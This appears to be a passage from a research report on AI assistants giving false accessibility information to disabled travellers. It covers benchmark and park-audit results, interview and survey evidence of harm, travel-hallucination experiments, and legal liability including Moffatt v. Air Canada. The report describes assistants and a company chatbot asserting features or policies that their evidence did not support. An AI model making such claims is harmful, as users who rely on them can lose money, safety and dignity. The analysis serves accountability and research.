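The commercial systems did much better here than on written claims. When one of them chose an image, it was right 84% to 93% of the time. They differed mainly in how often they chose one. GPT-5.2 picked the correct image only 95 times, but it picked a wrong one only 7 times. Qwen nearly always chose an image, and in 67 cases it chose the right feature at the wrong place. A traveller shown another building's level entrance would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

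Every set of 20 images in the test contained a correct one, so "none" was never the right answer. This favored systems that readily chose an image, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did. On a real hotel page with no picture of the entrance, the same tendency could lead Gemini to present the wrong door.

A system can also choose a correct picture without understanding what it shows. If a user asks about step-free access, a clear photograph of three steps at the right entrance counts as correct, which is reasonable because the user can see the steps. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 83% therefore measures how well it finds evidence. When it had to answer in words, it contradicted the reference more often than any other system.

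### Five archaeological parks

Unlike MAP, Armenio and Leonelli had an assessment made on site. Between 2022 and 2026, Armenio visited five archaeological parks in Spain and Italy and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions of accessibility. The last dimension, evaluation and monitoring, covers whether a park checks how well its own provision works. Armenio is trained in accessibility assessment and used the same method at every park. But only one person did the scoring, so nobody knows how far a second assessor would have agreed.

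On 6 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored the same parks from public online information, using web search and extended reasoning. It was instructed to score a dimension only if the evidence it retrieved supported a score, to mark the dimension "not assessable" otherwise, and to note the evidence behind every score. Each cell below gives the fieldwork score, then the model's, with a dash for "not assessable".

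| Park | Physical | Sensory | Cognitive | Programmes | Staff training | Technology | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva Pintada | 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / – |
| Valle dei Templi | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / – | 4 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Cerro de la Cabeza | 2 / 2 | 3 / – | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / – | 2 / 4 | 2 / – |
| Tiermes | 3 / 2 | 2 / – | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / – | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
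| Solunto | 3 / 2 | 2 / – | 2 / – | 2 / – | 2 / – | 2 / 3 | 1 / – |

The model found enough evidence to score 23 of the 35 cells, or 66%. It could score physical access and technology at every park, but staff training at only one. The gaps reflected how much each park publishes. At Solunto, the least documented park, the model could score only two of the seven dimensions.

In the 23 scored cells, the model's scores differed from the fieldwork scores by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. They matched in 11 cells, differed by one point in 10 and by two points in 2. The fieldwork scores only range from 1 to 4, which makes a small average error easier to achieve. An auditor who gave every cell a 3 without looking anything up would have been off by 0.78 points on average, only 0.17 more than the model with online evidence.

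Some of the largest errors came from parks' descriptions of themselves. The model gave Cueva Pintada the maximum score for physical access because the park's own materials called it "fully accessible", while Armenio gave it a 4. The model gave the Valle dei Templi a 3 for evaluation because of publicity about a participatory project, but the park scored 1 in the field. It gave Cerro de la Cabeza a 4 for technology because of its publicised virtual reality, which worked less well in practice. The model also missed provision that nobody had written about, such as sensory resources that Armenio found at Cerro de la Cabeza but the model could not find online.

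### The same audit in September

Armenio and Leonelli repeated the audit on 18 September with two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. They used a fresh session for each park, without access to the fieldwork scores or the July results. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 23 cells and Claude Opus 5 scored 26, with average differences from the fieldwork of 0.65 and 0.69. Between any two of the three runs, 74% to 86% of cells had the same classification as assessable or not assessable. Where both runs scored a cell, the scores were within one point at least 90% of the time.

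The direction of the errors was much less stable. In July, the model's scores were on average 0.26 points above the fieldwork, but the September averages were 0.48 and 0.38 points below it. Several official pages were unreachable that day, including Cueva Pintada's accessibility page and the Valle dei Templi website, so the models had to use press articles, reviews and other people's audits instead. The inflation therefore seems to depend on whether the model can read a park's own publicity. Armenio and Leonelli report that the three inflated scores stayed above the fieldwork in every run, but their table shows one exception, Fable 5.1's score of 4 for physical access at Cueva Pintada, which matches the fieldwork.

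Losing a web page also made some scores too low. Cueva Pintada's sensory score fell from 4 to 2 in both September runs, although nothing suggests that the park had changed, and "not assessable" might have been a better entry. Opus 5 gave Tiermes a 1 for sensory provision because listings of its services mentioned other facilities but nothing sensory, whereas Armenio had scored it 2. In both cases, the models treated missing information as evidence of missing provision, even though their instructions let them leave the cell blank.

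A different kind of conflict appeared at the Valle dei Templi, where one source listed two wheelchairs for visitors and another listed six. The audit could note the disagreement, but a chatbot that gives a one-line answer would probably give only one of the numbers.

No run produced *fabricated* provision, meaning a ramp, tour or device for which the model had no source. Armenio and Leonelli attribute this to the procedure, which required evidence and allowed the model to leave a dimension unscored. That is plausible, but they did not run the audit without those rules, so the result may be partly due to the models. The sample is also small. Finding no fabrications in 72 scored cells is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% per cell, even if the cells are independent.

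MAP's systems were also instructed to state only what the evidence supported, but they still contradicted the reference hundreds of times. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a claim copied from an outdated website can contradict MAP's reference without being fabricated. The park audit also used stronger models with more reasoning and required separate evidence for each score, which is much stricter than a general request to be careful.

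### Correcting online scores with fieldwork

If online audits err in a consistent way, a few site visits could show how to correct the rest. Armenio and Leonelli tried this with a statistical model in which both scores depend on the same underlying quantities:

fieldwork score = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + noise

online score = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + Δⱼ + noise

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how far park *i* lies above or below it, and bⱼ is how well parks in general do on dimension *j*. The correction Δⱼ is the amount by which online scores for dimension *j* tend to exceed fieldwork scores. The two kinds of score have separate noise terms because one may be less precise than the other.

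Using the July scores, they estimated that online scores exceeded fieldwork scores (Δ) by about 0.5 for evaluation and cognitive access, 0.4 for technology and almost zero for physical access. An online score of 4 for technology would therefore suggest a fieldwork score of around 3.6. Even after this correction, the online scores were noisier than the fieldwork scores, with a standard deviation of 0.77 against 0.56. Adding them to the fieldwork scores reduced the uncertainty about each park's overall level by roughly a tenth.

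With five parks, the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for every Δ includes zero, and the interval for evaluation depends on just two parks. The model also treats the blank cells as random, although they are mostly for the least documented parks and dimensions.

In September, Fable 5.1 scored four parks for cognitive access, and all four scores matched the fieldwork exactly. Subtracting the half point estimated in July would have made all four less accurate. Armenio and Leonelli propose auditing every site online and visiting a sample that includes both well-known and obscure ones. For the correction to hold, they would probably also have to repeat the online audits on several dates, because a single unreachable page moved a score by two points.

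## What happens to disabled people who rely on a false claim?

Nobody booked a trip using the answers in the Zurich test, so its hundreds of contradictions harmed no one. In ordinary use, the same answers could send a wheelchair user to a door with four steps. There is good evidence of what happens to people when a false claim comes from a hotel, a restaurant or a listing, but very little when it comes from an AI system. The immediate consequences are probably much the same, because the person faces the same barrier in either case.

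### When a hotel breaks its promise

NPR's December 2025 report *35 years after ADA, people with disabilities still find hotels unaccommodating* draws on interviews with 50 wheelchair users and a survey with more than 200 responses. None of the cases it describes involves AI.

Eileen Schoch, who uses a wheelchair after two strokes, travelled to Asheville, North Carolina, for her mother's funeral. She had phoned ahead about an accessible hotel room. The shower door was too narrow for her wheelchair, so she had sponge baths for three days. The bed was too high for her to reach, and the hotel gave her a cot. The grab bars were in the wrong place, so she couldn't use the toilet without help from her husband or daughter. She thought about changing hotels but wanted to be near her relatives, who had chosen this one because she had.

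Three other travellers in the report also relied on a specific promise.

| Traveller | Promise | What the traveller found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Mack | A reservations clerk said the airport shuttle had a wheelchair lift | No lift | She and her husband covered a mile to the airport before dawn, partly over a freeway overpass |
| Justina Thompson | A listing called a cabin wheelchair accessible | A wide entrance, but bedroom and bathroom doors too narrow for her wheelchair | Her children, aged 15, 13 and 11, carried her to the bathroom and to bed |
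| David Mengyan | An advertisement said a house had a lift | A lift that didn't work | Not reported |

Mack's case is the clearest example of a false claim creating physical danger. NPR also heard from people who had fallen from high beds, including a man who broke his collarbone, but those falls are less clearly linked to a false claim. Hotel beds in the US can now be 25 to 30 inches (64 to 76 cm) high, and the government has never set a standard for their height. A hotel can therefore apparently call a room accessible even if the guest can't get into bed. An assistant that repeats the label would match the hotel's record and arguably be accurate, but the guest could still get hurt.

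People rarely recover all the money they lose. Some respondents who complained got a refund, often a partial one, but most were offered hotel rewards points. Others spend money on their own equipment because they no longer trust hotels. One man travels with a folding shower chair that can cost $1,500, and some people buy a $150 chair when they arrive and leave it behind.

Schoch said the experience made her feel like "a second-class citizen". Thompson's loss of dignity also involved her children, and she called the trip terrible for all of them.

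False claims can also spoil social events or keep people away from them. Tricia Crimmins reported in the Daily Dot that Taylor Lindsay-Noel, who uses a wheelchair, missed a friend's birthday meal at a Toronto restaurant because it had no ramp. Lindsay-Noel said she had phoned several times and that staff had assured her the restaurant was accessible. Its Google page also listed it as wheelchair accessible. This case did not involve AI either, but an assistant that relied on the Google listing would have given her the same wrong answer.

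Abigail Fernandes, who has multiple sclerosis, told NPR that she arrived 90 minutes late at a close friend's wedding reception. The hotel she had researched and booked had no room available with an accessible bathroom, and she spent hours finding another. The hotel may have described its rooms correctly but given the accessible ones to other guests, a problem many respondents complained about. An accurate statement that a hotel has accessible rooms wouldn't prevent that. None of these accounts describes a missed work commitment, but respondents said they travel for work, so such cases presumably occur.

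Even phoning ahead to check a chatbot's answer can fail. Schoch, Mack and Lindsay-Noel had all spoken to someone at the business beforehand. Journalists tend to choose striking stories, so these cases can't show how often businesses break such promises.

### Leaving, checking and staying away

AccessAble, the company that surveys venues, ran a public survey between the end of 2023 and mid-2024. The survey, which was not about AI, received more than 1,000 responses, 81% of them from disabled people and the rest from carers, relatives and professionals.

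In AccessAble's survey, 73% of respondents said they had had to leave a venue because it wasn't accessible. The most common reason was that promised features weren't available, but AccessAble's summary doesn't give the share who chose that reason, and it could be a minority. Like the figures from Euan's Guide, 73% is a share of people, not of visits. AccessAble also sells access guides, so it benefits if poor information is seen as a serious problem. Even so, the result suggests that cases like Schoch's are not isolated.

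Most of the burden falls before the trip. Ninety-five percent of respondents check access before going somewhere new, and they typically spend between 20 minutes and an hour on each place. At that rate, a weekend with an unfamiliar hotel, three restaurants and two museums would take two to six hours to check. An assistant that answered correctly in a minute would save a great deal of that work, but if its answers are unreliable, the traveller still has to check each one.

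In the same survey, 77% of respondents had also avoided a venue because they couldn't find information about its accessibility. A false claim that a venue is inaccessible would presumably have a similar effect, and a stronger one on people who would have phoned to ask if they had found no information.

Armenio and Leonelli argue that the harms of wrongly describing a site as inaccessible and wrongly describing it as accessible are "sharply asymmetric". They say the first error loses the site a visitor, while someone who travels because of the second loses money, energy and dignity. They don't measure either harm. Their argument seems right for a single museum visit, but it treats the first error mainly as a loss to the site, although the disabled person loses the visit too. If the only hotel near a funeral is accessible and an assistant says it isn't, a wheelchair user might not go to the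 funeral.

A false claim that a place is inaccessible is also harder to discover. Schoch learned that the hotel's promise was false when she saw the room. Someone who stays home because an assistant's answer listed steps at the Alder's entrance may never learn that the entrance is level, and may avoid the hotel for years.

### Twelve interviews about AI assistants

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, in which Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants about their disabilities. One participant, P4, uses a wheelchair and asks ChatGPT for accessible outings. "Sometimes it says something is accessible," P4 said, but when P4 checked, "it's not really accessible."

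"Sometimes" suggests that this happened more than once. The paper doesn't specify the places or the missing features, and it doesn't describe a wasted journey. P4 was one of five participants who checked output that mattered for access before relying on it, which is probably how P4 found the errors. An appendix counts three people under "wrong accessibility claims or hallucination", but that category could include errors unrelated to places, and the main text attributes a wrong accessibility claim only to P4.

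The other four who checked are blind or have low vision, and their examples mostly concern documents. One texts a sighted daughter to ask whether something looks right, and another had a friend check the formatting of a CV. So five out of 12 is not an estimate of how many disabled travellers check what an assistant says about a hotel.

Another five participants reported that an assistant had ignored a physical limit it had been told about. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell, and the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another, who can't stand, was warned not to stand up too quickly. A participant with a spinal cord injury got exercises that require using the wrists.

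An assistant that overlooks a traveller's wheelchair can recommend a hotel with steps at the door without saying anything false about the hotel. This is a different fault from an unsupported claim, but it could have the same result for the traveller. The participants mostly described such lapses as annoying, and none of those three examples was hard to correct. A traveller who discovered the steps after making a non-refundable booking could lose the money.

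The interviewees were experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology, so they may be better than most people at spotting errors. Someone who has just started using a wheelchair, and has never arrived at an "accessible" hotel to find steps, has less reason to doubt an AI's answer.

### Why people use tools they doubt

Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, 17 of whom used generative AI. No participant trusted it unconditionally, but many used it anyway because the alternatives were worse or didn't exist.

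One student relied on Zoom's automatic transcription because her school hadn't provided any, and thought she might have had to retake the course without it. Another participant said he has to train the people who help him and deal with their nervousness, while an AI tool doesn't react emotionally to his equipment. Kim appreciates human help but said it makes her "feel more disabled". Fran called AI "kind of a means to an end" in a mostly inaccessible world.

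Kim also said she trusts the tools because she uses them every day. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a sign of necessity rather than real confidence. They may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that people come to trust what they use constantly. The difference matters for access claims because someone who uses a tool reluctantly is more likely to check its answers than someone who has grown used to it.

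The paper uses the term *accessibility tax* for the extra money, time and effort that disabled people must spend to get the same benefit from a technology as everyone else. Some participants couldn't easily afford a paid version. Others had to disclose their disability to get useful answers, or rewrite their questions several times. Many had to check the results by asking relatives or doctors, searching Google or comparing two AI tools.

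The examples are mainly about reading, writing and health, so applying them to travel is an inference. But people seem to have at least as much reason to rely on a doubtful tool when the alternative is up to an hour of research for every new restaurant. Comparing sources may also work less well for accessibility than for medical questions, because several sources may all repeat what the owner entered on one form.

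Some participants used AI only for tasks where a mistake would matter little. This rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a question like whether a hotel entrance is accessible, which sounds trivial even though the answer can decide whether the trip is possible.

### When checking is itself inaccessible

*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* argues that the risks of AI grow when its input or output is inaccessible to the user, because the user then can't check one against the other. For example, a wheelchair user can check a photograph of an entrance for a step, but a blind visitor who asks about tactile paving and receives a photograph needs a person or a tool to describe it. If that tool is another AI system, its description is also unverified.

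*AI, Accessibility, and Trust* is a personal blog post for the Digital Accessibility Centre by Chris, one of its auditors, who has been blind since birth. He writes that sighted people can check an AI system's answer about an image by looking, while blind people often can't. He uses such tools regularly, but not where he could be in physical danger: "I would never trust AI to tell me when to cross the road."

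Written answers can have the same problem. Nicole, a blind designer in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups, asked an AI tool which items on a form were selected. It answered that they were the ones with red check marks. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of blind people seeking technical help, also found answers that depended on visual references, and concluded that verifying information places a disproportionate burden on blind users. A hotel recommendation could fail similarly by directing a blind guest to "the door beside the blue sign".

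Other disabilities make it hard to check a claim by phone. A deaf guest, or one whose speech strangers find hard to understand, may not be able to phone the hotel. Siân, a wheelchair user with limited use of her hands, told the Digital Accessibility Centre that she kept pressing the wrong number in an automated phone menu until ChatGPT explained where each option led. She might need that help again to check a chatbot's claim by phone.

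Johnson and colleagues suggest that people with memory impairments may lose track of which answers they have checked, and that people who find planning difficult may struggle to judge whether an answer is reliable. They did not test either claim. One participant, Lex, described having too little energy left to check. An access guide with hundreds of measurements is excellent evidence, but it may be too much for someone who is already exhausted.

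Checking a claim protects some disabled people more than others. A sighted wheelchair user with time to spare can compare photographs, read reviews and phone the hotel. A blind guest who travels alone has fewer independent ways to check, and so depends more on the first answer being right.

### Experiments with wrong travel advice

Researchers have tested how travellers react to AI errors, but not to errors about access. *AI Hallucinations in Tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) reports two experiments with students at a Spanish university. In the first, 1,004 students imagined planning a three-day trip to Barcelona and saw screenshots of ChatGPT's advice. About half also saw a correction saying that ChatGPT had given the wrong location for one attraction, recommended a restaurant that didn't exist, and suggested a route that was a bad idea because of distance and terrain.

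Students who saw the correction rated the advice as less accurate, at 3.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5. But the experiment found no significant direct effect on their intention to follow the itinerary. Errors affected intention only indirectly, through the students' other judgements. The paper emphasises a chain in which errors lower perceived accuracy, which lowers perceived usefulness, then trust and finally intention. The size of each indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its path:

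errors → accuracy → usefulness → trust → intention: −0.150 × 0.672 × 0.241 × 0.704 ≈ −0.017

errors → trust → intention: −0.279 × 0.704 ≈ −0.196

The path straight through trust is more than ten times as large as the chain. The students seem to have lost trust in ChatGPT when they saw that it was wrong, without necessarily reconsidering how useful it was. All these judgements came from the same questionnaire, so the order of the steps is an assumption of the model, not a finding of the experiment.

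In the second experiment, 241 students also read a message about a friend who had followed ChatGPT's advice. Their intention to follow the itinerary averaged 4.9 if the friend's trip went well and 3.3 if it went badly, for example because the restaurant was closed. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues conclude that errors do more damage when they have visible consequences. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The reported group sizes imply that everyone who read about a bad trip had also seen errors in the advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bad trip from the effect of the errors. They also call an interaction significant although its p-value is 0.183, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

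Other studies disagree about how much errors put people off. *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found in six experiments that people had stronger intentions to visit a destination when the incorrect information was absent. *Understanding the role and impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) hallucination* (Christensen, Hansen and Wilson, 2025) used survey responses and, according to Rejón-Guardia and colleagues, found that people sometimes accept itineraries with obvious errors because the advice seems neutral or personal to them.

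Rejón-Guardia and colleagues report no measure of disability and no separate results for disabled students, though some may have been disabled. The errors the students encountered were also fairly harmless. A student who finds one restaurant closed can usually eat at the next, but a wheelchair user who can't enter one restaurant because of a step may find a step at the next one too.

Another difference is that the students who received wrong advice learned what was wrong with it before deciding whether to follow it, whereas a traveller who is wrongly told that the Alder has a level entrance finds out only on arrival. The experiments are therefore better evidence about trust after an error than about how many people would act on an error they hadn't noticed.

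Even the loss of trust may affect disabled people differently. A student who is disappointed with ChatGPT can easily go back to guidebooks and search engines. But many of the people who spoke to Johnson and colleagues already distrusted AI and used it anyway. A bad experience might lead them to check its claims more without using it less, or to reject accurate claims about places they could have enjoyed.

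### Why there are so few documented incidents

Published accounts of an AI system misleading a disabled person about access at a real place seem very rare. The clearest first-hand account, from P4, doesn't describe a failed trip. The false answer about wheelchair taxis in St. Louis isn't a documented harm either, because the writer recognised the error.

A few similar cases don't concern access. *NaviNote* (2026) tested a system that helps blind and low-vision people explore their surroundings. In one case out of 605, a participant believed a fabricated answer about whom a statue depicted. That rate is low, but it comes from one research system and can't be applied to commercial assistants answering questions about hotels.

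The lack of reports could mean that the harm is rare, either because disabled travellers seldom ask assistants about access or because they nearly always check the answers. But 12 interviews in which nobody mentioned a failed trip are very weak evidence that it is rare. Even if the 12 people had been chosen at random and all been asked about failed trips, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 22% of users having had one (1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22).

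Harm could also be fairly common without leaving much of a record. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a feature they need, 100 get a false yes, and 90 of those discover the error by checking. The other ten arrive to find the feature missing. Only one of NPR's 200 or so respondents had complained to the US Justice Department, despite their many bad experiences with hotels. If each of the ten had a one-in-200 chance of making a formal complaint, the chance of any complaint would be about 5%. The complaint rate is very rough and the other numbers are invented, so they show only that a lack of complaints doesn't rule out harm.

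People may also fail to recognise an AI error when it affects them. *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026) describes visually impaired people who used an AI assistant while making their own assistive devices from a toolkit. The assistant sometimes invented features that the toolkit didn't have, and three participants couldn't understand why their designs had failed. Similarly, a guest who finds a step at the Alder may not know whether the chatbot invented the level entrance or copied it from a form the owner filled in wrongly, and will probably complain to the receptionist either way.

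## Who is legally answerable for a false accessibility claim?

A traveller misled about access probably has the strongest case against a hotel or venue that made the false claim on its own website. The law is less settled for booking platforms, and least settled for the developers of general assistants such as ChatGPT. The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement to a customer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, concerned air fares, so applying it to a missing lift means arguing by analogy.

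### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but didn't pay.

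The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim for *negligent misrepresentation*, which can arise when a seller doesn't take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The claimant has to prove five things. The right-hand column applies them to a case where the Alder's own chatbot has promised a wheelchair user a level entrance.

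| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | The Alder's guest |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed a duty of care | Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service | The hotel is selling the guest a room |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Air Canada's own page contradicted it | The entrance has four steps |
| The defendant was negligent | Air Canada took too little care over the chatbot's accuracy | The hotel let its chatbot answer from a blank field |
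| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to trust the chatbot less than the page | The guest asked about steps and booked because of the answer |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt paid full fare | The guest pays for a second hotel |

An unsupported claim that happens to be true fails the second test, however careless the hotel was. A false claim that a place is inaccessible may fail the fifth, because someone who stays at home after a chatbot wrongly lists steps misses a trip but may not have spent any money.

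Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The same reasoning would apply to a hotel whose access page is correct but whose chatbot is wrong.

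The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed. The decision therefore doesn't show whether a clear term would have protected the airline.

Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be C$20 too low, because the decision lists the total price of the two tickets as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36 and one of the reduced fares used for comparison is C$10 too high.

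Such small sums rarely justify hiring a lawyer, and neither side seems to have used one. Moffatt had no representative, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

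Armenio and Leonelli argue that the decision's principle extends to accessibility. That seems right for a hotel's own chatbot, because one business sells the room, runs the website and makes the statement. It is less clear that the principle applies when those roles are split among three companies. The decision is also little help in valuing the harm. Rivers compared two fares, but there is no similar comparison for valuing three days without a usable shower.

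### What US hotels must describe

The US regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Title 28* requires a business that owns, leases or operates a place of lodging to "identify and describe accessible features" of its hotels and rooms in enough detail for disabled people to assess independently whether a room meets their needs. This duty has applied to reservations since March 2012.

According to the Justice Department's explanation of the rule, available in Corada's *Section 36.302(e) Hotel Reservations*, a hotel built to the department's 1991 access standards may only need to state that it is accessible and describe each accessible room's type, beds, bathing facility and communication features, such as visual alarms. An older hotel should also describe its accessible entrances, the routes to reception and to the room, and important features that fall short of the standards, such as a door only 30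 inches (76 cm) wide.

An entry like the Alder's "accessible rooms: yes" would be too vague for either kind of hotel. The department expects a description to specify whether the bathroom has a bathtub or a roll-in shower, but it accepts that a reservation system isn't an accessibility survey. McKeown (2022), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the western states, called the rule ambiguous about how much detail hotels must give.

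The rule does not separately require descriptions to be true. But a false description can hardly help a guest assess a room, so a court would probably treat an invented roll-in shower as a breach. The rule also covers reservations made "by any means", which should include those made through a hotel chatbot. That phrase was missing when the department first published the rule in 2010. LoPresti (2026), in *28 CFR 36.302*, an article for a compliance firm, explains that the department had deleted it by accident and restored it in March 2011.

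This rule covers only lodging, so restaurants have no duty under it. A neighbouring rule on tickets covers theatres and stadiums, and requires the seller, when a customer asks, to describe accessible seats in enough detail for the customer to judge them.

The hotel rule is part of the regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A private claimant who wins under that part of the Act can get a court order requiring the hotel to correct its information, but not damages. A guest who wants to recover the cost of a second hotel has to bring a different claim, such as one for negligent misrepresentation or under a state consumer statute.

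### Who can bring a case

American courts also disagree about who may enforce the hotel rule. Deborah Laufer, a disabled woman from Florida, sued many hotels whose websites lacked the required information, although she had no plans to stay at them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023), three federal appeals courts had ruled that she could bring such cases and three that she could not.

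The Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement but did not resolve it. After a lower court disciplined her lawyer, Laufer dropped her remaining suits, and the justices dismissed the case because no live dispute remained. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court left itself free to act differently in a future case. Justice Thomas would have decided the question, and Ballotpedia's *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* records his conclusion that Laufer had no right to sue.

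A wheelchair user who booked the Alder and found steps is in a stronger position to sue than Laufer was, because she intended to stay there and suffered a loss. The dispute over standing matters more for testers, who check many hotels to enforce the rule. They could ask a hundred hotel chatbots about roll-in showers and compare the answers with the rooms, which few ordinary guests would do. Where courts follow Justice Thomas's view, testers could publish their findings but not sue over them.

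### Accessible websites and truthful descriptions

British and European law separates the duty to make a service usable by disabled people from the duty to describe it truthfully.

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, which can include giving information in an accessible format. A hotel could meet that duty with a booking page that works with a screen reader, even if the page advertises a lift the hotel doesn't have. A claimant might argue that giving false information about access is also a failure to make reasonable adjustments, but the Act fits this argument less naturally than it fits a complaint about an unreadable page.

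The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that has applied since June 2025, also deals mainly with the interface. It requires online shops, including booking sites, to be usable by disabled people. Online sellers must also pass on accessibility information about what they sell, if the responsible business has supplied it. It is uncertain whether this covers a hotel's showers, because the directive leaves requirements for buildings largely to national governments. Even if it does, the rule wouldn't require anyone to supply missing information.

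Consumer law is better suited to false claims. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from giving false information about the main characteristics of a product or service if the information is likely to change a consumer's decision. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a similar ban. Both laws can apply to booking platforms as well as hotels.

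Under the directive, the usual test is a practice's effect on the average consumer, who may not care what kind of shower a room has. But if a business directs the practice at a particular group, the test is its effect on the average member of that group. An assistant that tells a wheelchair user "yes, the shower is level" seems to meet that condition easily, while a generated listing that mentions the shower in passing to all readers may not.

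### The booking platform

The US hotel rule applies to businesses that own, lease or operate lodging, so it doesn't cover an ordinary booking platform. The Justice Department considered including such platforms but decided against it because they depend on hotels for the information. Instead, it requires hotels to supply details of their accessible features to the platforms they use. If a hotel does so and the platform fails to pass the details on, the department says the hotel "will not be responsible".

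That division was reasonable in 2010, when the likely failure was an omission, but it works badly when a platform's own model adds false information. Suppose the Alder correctly tells a platform that its accessible rooms have bathtubs, and the platform's software writes "roll-in showers" in the listing. The platform has no duty under the rule, and the hotel can argue that it met its own duty. The guest may then have no claim against either under the regulation written for this purpose.

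The hotel's protection is less secure than it looks because it appears only in the department's explanation, not in the rule. LoPresti found no decision interpreting that protection. Ticket sellers have no comparable exemption, and an outside vendor that acquires tickets for accessible seats must follow the ticket rules itself.

A guest could still sue the platform for misrepresentation or under consumer law. The platform's first defence would probably be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. An article in Reason sets out the argument that a chatbot gets no such protection because it provides the information itself.

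Two rulings from March 2026 suggest that Section 230 protection may depend on whether a platform's AI helped write a false claim or only spread it. The same federal judge in California decided both cases on the same day, and both concerned fraudulent share advertisements on Meta's platforms. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the investors who sued in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text. The judge refused to dismiss their case under Section 230. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth*, whose likenesses the fraudsters had used as false endorsements, complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by others, and Section 230 defeated their claim.

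Applied to a booking platform, the two rulings would give roughly the following results.

| What the platform shows | Where the falsehood began | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's own false sentence, unchanged | The hotel | Yes |
| A ranking that puts that hotel first | The hotel | Probably, as in *Suddeth* |
| A generated rewrite of the hotel's false sentence | The hotel | Uncertain |
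| A generated claim about a feature the hotel never mentioned | The platform's model | Probably not, as in *Bouck* |

The third row is the hardest to decide. A platform whose model faithfully rewrote the hotel's claim can argue that it added nothing false. But in *Bouck* the fraudsters had also supplied the basic message, and the judge still regarded the generated wording as "the creation of Meta". Records of where each claim came from would be important evidence in such a case.

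*Bouck* is also a weaker precedent than its headline suggests. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it. That law wouldn't bar a claim about a hotel shower, but the dismissal shows that a claimant who gets past Section 230 can still lose.

Lawyers disagree about how far courts will extend Section 230 to generative AI. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), expected courts to extend it as far as possible. A Senate bill to deny AI companies immunity for generated content had failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI at an early stage.

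An early ruling on immunity matters because most of a lawsuit's expense comes later. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company denied immunity at the outset can't appeal immediately. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises the decision for exposing online services to long and costly lawsuits. Those costs could make a platform more willing to settle with a misled guest.

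If the platform isn't immune, the guest still has to prove their case. Negligence would probably be the main dispute. The platform can argue that it took reasonable care if it copied the hotel's entry accurately, but its defense is much weaker if its model invented the feature. Blaming the software wouldn't help much. In *Bouck*, Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the advertisements, and the judge didn't accept this as an excuse for failing to notice the fraud. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the difficult question of what a company knows when software does its checking.

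Regulators can also act. *AI Concierge Services*, an August 2026 guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists room features among the details that a travel assistant could unlawfully misstate. It cites the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has said there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

### The developer of a general assistant

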